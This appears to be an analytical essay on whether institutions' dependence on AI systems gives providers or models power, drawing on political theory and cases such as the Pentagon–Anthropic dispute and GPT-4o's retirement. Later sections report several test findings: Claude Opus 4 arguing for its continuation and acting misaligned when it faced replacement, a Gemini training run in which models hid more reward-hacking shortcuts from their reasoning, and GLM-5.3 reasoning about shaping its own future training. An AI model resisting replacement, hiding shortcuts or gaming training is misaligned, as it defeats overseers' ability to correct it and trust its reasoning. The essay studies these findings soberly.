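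This fits Friedrich's rule well, since an identifiable party was known to be willing to punish. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban, so any company that had also dropped Claude from its civilian work would have adapted to a penalty that was never imposed.

The government said it feared Anthropic, and Michael argued in a memo of March 2 that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That ability would have given Anthropic extraordinary leverage over its customer. But in August Lin found that it had no such ability, and the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military's systems, the company can't alter or update it, shut it down, or see how people use it. It can only supply a new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two restrictions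 central to the dispute.

If officials believed the off switch existed, they anticipated a reaction that could not have happened, but Lin doubted that they believed it. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael had emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say the two sides were very close to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

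The government also raised a narrower fear, that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive than the first court. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the appeals court hears challenges under the other law. In April it refused to suspend that designation, and on September 25 it upheld the designation with one judge dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In October, Vincent reported, seventeen former officials asked the court to reconsider and warned that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors."

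The benefits managers feared their provider and gave in to keep their model. The Pentagon also feared its provider, but it got rid of its model so that it would never have to give in. It could do this because it had other companies to turn to and could afford the change.

It also tried to prevent any provider from putting it in this position again. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, directs agencies to use models from several vendors and to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system in use. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was certain that the dispute with Anthropic had prompted the memorandum, while the procurement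 lawyer Jessica Tillipman saw a broader concern about dependence on single suppliers. Michael likewise told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not there was a dispute.

The Pentagon was buying a fallback. Spare models require money and staff time, and an agency that never needs them may come to see them as waste.

### Wanting the next model

Although Anthropic couldn't take back a model it had delivered, it could decide who got the next one. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and limited access to about 40 organisations. These included the NSA, even though it is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic (Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)).

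Ten days after that report, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) described a draft plan to let agencies get around the designation. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in." The Pentagon itself was still using Claude under the old terms, but without the latest updates. The June memorandum allowed agencies to keep a banned supplier for up to a year where national security required it. Breaking Defense links this exception to Mythos.

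This comes closer to Friedrich's test than anything else in the case. The government partly retreated from its decision, largely because agencies wanted something that one company controlled. Anthropic did not need to threaten anyone. But the retreat was limited. The Pentagon reaffirmed the blacklist in September, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that was not entirely united.

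The Pentagon also did not accept Anthropic's two restrictions in exchange for the new model. It may have accepted similar ones from OpenAI and Google. Both companies agreed to allow all lawful uses in classified work, but they say their contracts respect the same two limits. Scientific American reports that OpenAI added its protections against surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. If these clauses work as the companies claim, the Pentagon did make concessions on surveillance and weapons, but under pressure that had little to do with the cost of removing Claude.

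A provider's gain from controlling the next model depends on how quickly the current one goes out of date. A benefits office might be happy to sort forms with the same model for five years. Michael told reporters that the leading AI company changes every month, perhaps every week. Such rapid change makes a frozen model less attractive, but it also means that a rival may soon offer a model as good as the one the provider is withholding.

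### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI's customers made it bring back a model it had withdrawn. The company launched GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for more than a year. Many users were furious. Some had arranged their work around GPT-4o, some preferred its writing style, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

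Here OpenAI made a decision, then quickly retreated because of an identifiable group. By Friedrich's reasoning, we should expect the company to have considered that group's reaction from then on, and there are signs that it did. When it released GPT-5.1 in November, it kept GPT-5 available to subscribers for three months without waiting for complaints. Careful software companies often do this anyway, so the evidence is only suggestive.

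The subscribers had the leverage. OpenAI gave up the simpler product it wanted because it expected to lose their goodwill and money. Coca-Cola did much the same in 1985, when it brought back its original recipe after 79 days, and nobody concludes that the recipe had power over the company. The comparison would not hold if GPT-4o had cultivated users' affection in order to stay in service, but their attachment is enough to explain OpenAI's reversal.

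On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. People protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. An individual user who loved the model may have lost as much in February as in August, but there were far fewer such users, so OpenAI had less to lose by ignoring them. Users' suffering over the loss of a system gives them influence over the provider only if the provider loses something too.

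The episode is weaker evidence about institutions, because in August 2025 OpenAI left GPT-4o available to companies that had built it into their own software. An office that used the model that way would not have had to do anything.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some AI systems have no provider that can withdraw them. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't get that copy back.

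In an invented example, American companies start adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. A congressional committee considers this a security risk and calls for early restrictions because it believes removing the models later would take years.

If the committee is right, the models will be very hard to withdraw, but their Chinese developers will gain little leverage from this. They cannot threaten to switch off a model running in an American company's data centre. They could stop publishing new versions, but their customers would keep the old ones. An institution can therefore rely heavily on a system without giving its maker any leverage.

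Reliance could still affect policy. If Congress waits three years to consider a ban on Chinese models, thousands of companies might depend on them by then, and legislators might drop the ban because of the disruption it would cause. They would be acting like the managers who shelved the privacy rule, even though no developer had asked them to drop the ban or could have punished them for refusing. The committee's argument for acting early assumes something like this. Meanwhile, a company that expects a ban may avoid Chinese models now, in which case the company is anticipating Congress's reaction.

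Years may be too long an estimate for a single company, since the Pentagon replaced Claude on classified networks in about seven months. A committee that wanted restrictions would also have reason to stress how hard removal would become. But the Pentagon could order its units to report what they used, and nobody has a list of every American company that runs a downloaded model. Even the Pentagon's contractors had trouble. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know which of its programs depend on Anthropic.

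Customisation also makes an AI system more expensive to withdraw. A company that has spent months adapting a model to its own records would have to repeat the work on another one. This expense would result from the company's own earlier decisions, and the developer would get nothing from them.

### Outages, switches and spare clerks

Sudden interruptions are useful evidence because they give people no time to prepare. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the GitHub output of Italian software developers with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days, then recovered.

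This suggests a sharp but short-lived loss. However, Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose, so some of the developers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it. Developers also relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now. In this case OpenAI, which could withdraw the system, was the party that changed its policy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to its use of their data.

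Providers sometimes cut off customers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, less than a week's notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a rival. Windsurf looked for other companies to run Claude for it and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. Anthropic restored access the following month, when a different company bought Windsurf. Windsurf survived the gap, but a benefits office that uses an AI system has good reason to check how much notice its own contract guarantees.

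Replacement can also be easy. One company with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model so it could keep serving the US Food and Drug Administration. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model on the Pentagon's classified networks was simple. Rebuilding everything that people had arranged around Claude and retraining them was slow.

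Retraining staff matters because each model makes different kinds of mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made new ones. Caseworkers who had learned that the old model misread birthdays might not notice that the new one misread addresses. Switching would then harm claimants who received the wrong decision, and that harm might never appear in the office's accounts.

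A second model is a fallback only if it works when the first one doesn't. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so an office that paid for both could have lost access to both.

Clerks can work without Cloudflare, but their skills may fade as they use AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, not randomised, so other things, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

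If the same thing happened to the clerks in the benefits office, the calculation would change. While the clerks are still good at sorting claims, losing the model means a loss of 10, and the strict privacy rule is worth 7 against 6 for the lax one. After a few years in which they hardly ever sort a claim, the loss might rise to 14. The strict rule would then be worth 5.8, so the office would go back to the lax one, even though the model was no more likely to fail and the provider had done nothing. The office could prevent this by having its clerks sort a share of the claims by hand every week, but managers would have to defend the expense for as long as the model kept working.

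## Does it matter whether the system wants anything?

The benefits office whose clerks are out of practice goes back to the lax privacy rule whether or not its model wants anything, because its managers only have to expect a failure and dread the backlog. The model's aims, if it has any, matter more for deciding who has power over the office. US Steel wanted to avoid the expense of cutting pollution, and people in Gary knew it. Political theorists disagree about whether power requires a want like US Steel's, and researchers have only recently begun to look for such wants in AI systems.

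### Preferences as causes

In the 1950s, Robert Dahl described power as A getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions left out anticipated reactions because they required the powerful party to act. The Liberal public did nothing to stop Sir Edward Grey from promising to support France, so by those conditions it had no power over him.

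In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. A preference can cause an outcome through an order, a threat, or someone else's forecast. If the Liberals' opposition to a war with Germany kept Grey quiet, they had power over him, even if none of them knew he was considering an announcement.

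According to Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, Nagel put expected utility at the centre of his theory so that it could explain Friedrich's rule. In their version, B gives way before A has asked for anything if

p × r + q × t > d

Here r is the value to B of A's reward for complying, and t is the harm to B from A's penalty for refusing. B assigns probability p to the reward and q to the penalty, and d is how much B would rather not comply. The benefits managers expect no reward, so with their earlier estimates the left side is 0.3 × 20 = 6. That is more than the 4 points of privacy they would give up, so they shelve the strict rule.

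A software fault would give the same sum as an angry provider, so we can't tell from the sum whether the managers are giving way to anyone. Nagel's definition of power adds the missing condition that someone's wish must cause the outcome. Baldwin, in *Power and Social Exchange*, imagines someone who gets another person to take off a sweater by secretly raising the temperature in their room. A broken thermostat could have the same effect, but on Nagel's definition that wouldn't be power, because nobody's wish had raised the temperature.

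Baldwin quotes Nagel's advice to researchers that "attention should not generally focus upon exact sequences of action and response." A shopper who pays the price on the tag and a baker who accepts it have each anticipated the other, so an observer sees no bargaining. The observer would learn more by asking whether the outcome would have been different if one of them had wanted something else.

### Stricter and looser definitions

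In 1938 Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects." This is too narrow to cover anticipated reactions, since the Liberal public can't have intended to silence Grey if it did not know he was thinking of speaking. Bachrach and Baratz objected instead that the definition covers power over matter as well as people, so a farmer has power whenever he ploughs a field. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* discusses an account on which having power over people means being able to shape their reasoning and conduct on purpose. This account excludes power over matter but still requires intention.

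Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that an agent can have power without acting. In one example, a mafia godfather's henchmen murder a police officer without telling him, because they know he would want it. The godfather has done nothing, but his men would try to bring about whatever he wanted. Someone who drinks from a water system that never needs maintenance also gets what they want, but the pipes would still carry water if that person came to prefer kombucha. Abizadeh calls this merely benefiting, because the outcome does not vary with the person's preferences.

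Abizadeh goes further than Nagel by not requiring the preference to cause the outcome. A small-business owner who can't leave town may enjoy low taxes because the government fears that hundreds of other owners will leave. If all the owners came to want higher taxes to pay for a better-educated workforce, the owner who can't move would get that too. Abizadeh counts this as power, whereas Dowding would probably call it systematic luck.

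Other definitions of power require neither an intention nor a preference. In Lukes's example, a drug company has power over people it harms unknowingly, though he requires that the agent could have found out about the harm. Hayward, in her dialogue with Lukes, extends the word "power" to constraints that no agent controls. Metaphysicians use it more broadly, attributing "causal powers" to anything that can change something else, so in their sense acid has power over limestone.

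The table applies these definitions to the office that shelved its privacy rule. The provider knew nothing about the draft.

| What power requires | Does the provider have it? | Does the sorting model? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effects (Russell) | No | No |
| An outcome caused by the actor's preference (Nagel) | Yes, if the decision depends on what the provider wants | No |
| An outcome that varies with the agent's preferences (Abizadeh) | Yes, in the same case, or if the provider shares the wishes of companies the managers do fear | No |
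| Harm to someone's interests by an agent who could have known and acted differently (Lukes) | Yes, if claimants suffered and the office would otherwise have adopted the rule | No |
| Any effect on what people do | Yes | Yes |

Nagel's definition suits the question best, because even the public that restrained the Foreign Office would have no power under Russell's, while the scanner that makes staff remove staples would have power under the loosest. On Nagel's definition, the provider has power over the office if the managers are afraid of annoying it. It may also have power if they are worried only about the software, because a provider that wanted its customers to redact would probably have trained the model on redacted files, leaving the managers nothing to fear. The sorting model has no power in either case, because nothing suggests that it prefers whole letters.

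The provider could keep its power even if the managers were wrong about a penalty. Abizadeh notes that a godfather who couldn't take revenge would be just as powerful as long as his men believed he could. But if the managers were wrong about what the provider wanted, their decision would result from that mistake rather than from its preference. Bachrach and Baratz's "misanticipated reactions" include both errors, but only a mistake about preferences rules out power in Nagel's sense.

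To show that a model had power, an investigator has to find both a preference in the model and a decision that changes with it. If the sorting model preferred whole letters but sorted redacted ones just as well, and nobody knew about the preference, the office would do what it would have done anyway. The preference would then give the model no power.

### Models that object to replacement

A preference in Nagel's sense does not have to involve feelings. US Steel had no feelings about smoke, but it regularly chose the cheaper course and went to court when a regulator refused it more time. By that standard, a model has a preference if it acts to bring about the same outcome in different situations and finds another way when someone blocks the first. Abizadeh's account is stricter and requires preferences to respond to the agent's own judgment about reasons. Models have shown some behaviour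 of Nagel's kind in tests, and at least one company has changed its policy partly because of it.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of any it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model at retirement and record any preferences about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

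Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to keep studying old ones. It added, "most speculatively," that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason was safety, because some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced removal, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no other option. Changing methods while keeping the same end is roughly what we would expect from something with a preference. But the testers had closed off the alternatives, and a model that learned from human writing may just have been continuing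 a familiar kind of story, so the tests don't establish what it would do in a real retirement.

They still affected real decisions. Anthropic wrote that it would address the problem partly through training, but could also reduce the risk by handling retirements in ways "models are less likely to find concerning." This is Friedrich's rule with a model in Parliament's place, since the company adjusts its conduct to the reaction it expects from the model. The concession was small, however. Anthropic described keeping the weights as a low-cost step, and it continued to retire models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

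Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that it kept the model available to paying users, partly because many people were fond of it. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Staff review its weekly essays and post them without editing.

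In an earlier interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more help to users attached to a model that was about to retire. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. So Anthropic's actions differed when the two models' requests did. If those requests expressed preferences, the outcomes varied with what the models wanted, and Opus 3 has a little power over whether a newsletter exists.

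That condition is doubtful, because Anthropic itself warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. The company also decides which requests to grant, and it favours those that cost little. It would be better evidence of leverage if a model's objections had forced Anthropic to keep running it at great expense.

### Why Google leaves written reasoning alone

Google has adapted its training to a different kind of response. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google does not penalise a model during training when this reasoning mentions an improper shortcut, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why.

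Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which such a penalty accidentally reached the written reasoning. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

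If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would rise from about 11 to 46.

The model need not have wanted to hide anything. Training makes behaviour that escapes a penalty more common, and shortcuts the model did not mention escaped this one. Similarly, a farmer may stop using a pesticide because it breeds resistant insects, although no insect plans to resist it. Google is adapting to how a model would respond, but the model needs no preference to respond that way. Google also gives up little by leaving the reasoning alone, since the shortcuts became more common despite the penalty.

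### A model that wrote about its own training

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe something closer to a strategy. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and were reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model occasionally considered how its present actions might shape future models. It sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and at other times considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. The researchers had not tried to provoke this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training or future models.

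Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well during training so that it keeps those goals and can pursue them afterwards. But in their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developer intended. Their best guess is that the habit developed from the model's reasoning about how to earn rewards earlier in training.

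In these transcripts the model anticipates how its developer will react through training, so by Friedrich's rule the influence would belong to the developer. But a model that chose its behaviour to pass certain goals on to its successors would be pursuing an outcome of its own. If its developer changed the training to prevent this, the developer would be responding to a strategy, as officials do when they expect a company to fight an order in court. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for this reasoning during training and disclose it publicly.

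Google's experience is a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. If training can make a model write less about shortcuts while taking more of them, its written reasoning is an incomplete record of what drives its behaviour. A developer who found none of Højmark and Newman's "update-aware reasoning" in that record could not conclude that the model had no such aims.

### Survival without wanting

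People's adjustments could favour some AI systems over others even if no system wants anything. If offices built their forms and software around certain models, and providers were slower to retire those models because customers would complain, those models would make up a growing share of the ones in use.

In an invented market of 100 models, half are embedded, meaning that customers have built systems that depend on them. Each year providers retire 20 per cent of the embedded models and 50 per cent of the others, and replace every one they retire. Half of the replacements become embedded. Although no model tries to survive, the embedded share rises from 50 per cent to 57.5 per cent after a year and eventually settles at about 71 per cent, when providers are retiring about 14 models of each kind every year.

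But the new models in this example are no more likely to become embedded than the old ones were. Developers decide what the next AI model will be like, so it doesn't automatically inherit traits as the offspring of living things do. A trait that made customers dependent would spread among new models only if developers copied it, perhaps without noticing. They might, for instance, train a new model on ratings from users who were attached to the old one.

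Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. The method could help show whether such ratings were spreading the trait, but not whether an embedded model stays in service longer, because that depends on customers and budgets.

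There are a few signs that providers keep models people are attached to, including OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o and Anthropic's treatment of Opus 3. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers to switch to the recommended replacement as soon as possible. So the provider usually retires the old model, and customers adapt again to its replacement.

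To show that selection occurred, researchers would need the histories of many models, including ones that providers retired early. They would measure how much customers had built around each model before anyone discussed retiring it, then check whether the models with more built around them lasted longer than others of similar quality, price and running cost. Without that comparison, quality alone could explain why those models lasted longer, since people build around good models and providers keep them. Researchers would have stronger evidence if chance had decided which model customers built around, for example because a popular claims program happened to support only one of two equally good models.

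Researchers would also have to separate the adjustments people make for a particular model from those they make for AI in general. For example, a software project whose AGENTS.md file works with several companies' coding agents has adjusted to AI in general, which makes each agent easier to replace.

A model that survives because people have built around it benefits only if it has interests and its survival serves them. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep smallpox virus, but not for the virus's sake. Similarly, the provider of an embedded model gains years of fees, and the office using the model avoids the trouble of switching, even if the model has no interests.

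If some models have interests, we can't assume they want to be preserved. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested restarting old models from time to time, saying this would do more to satisfy their self-preservation than storage alone. But Opus 3 told Anthropic that it was at peace with its retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure to guide future models, which is not a request to keep running. A model might also spend years doing work it would rather not do because offices had organized their work around it.
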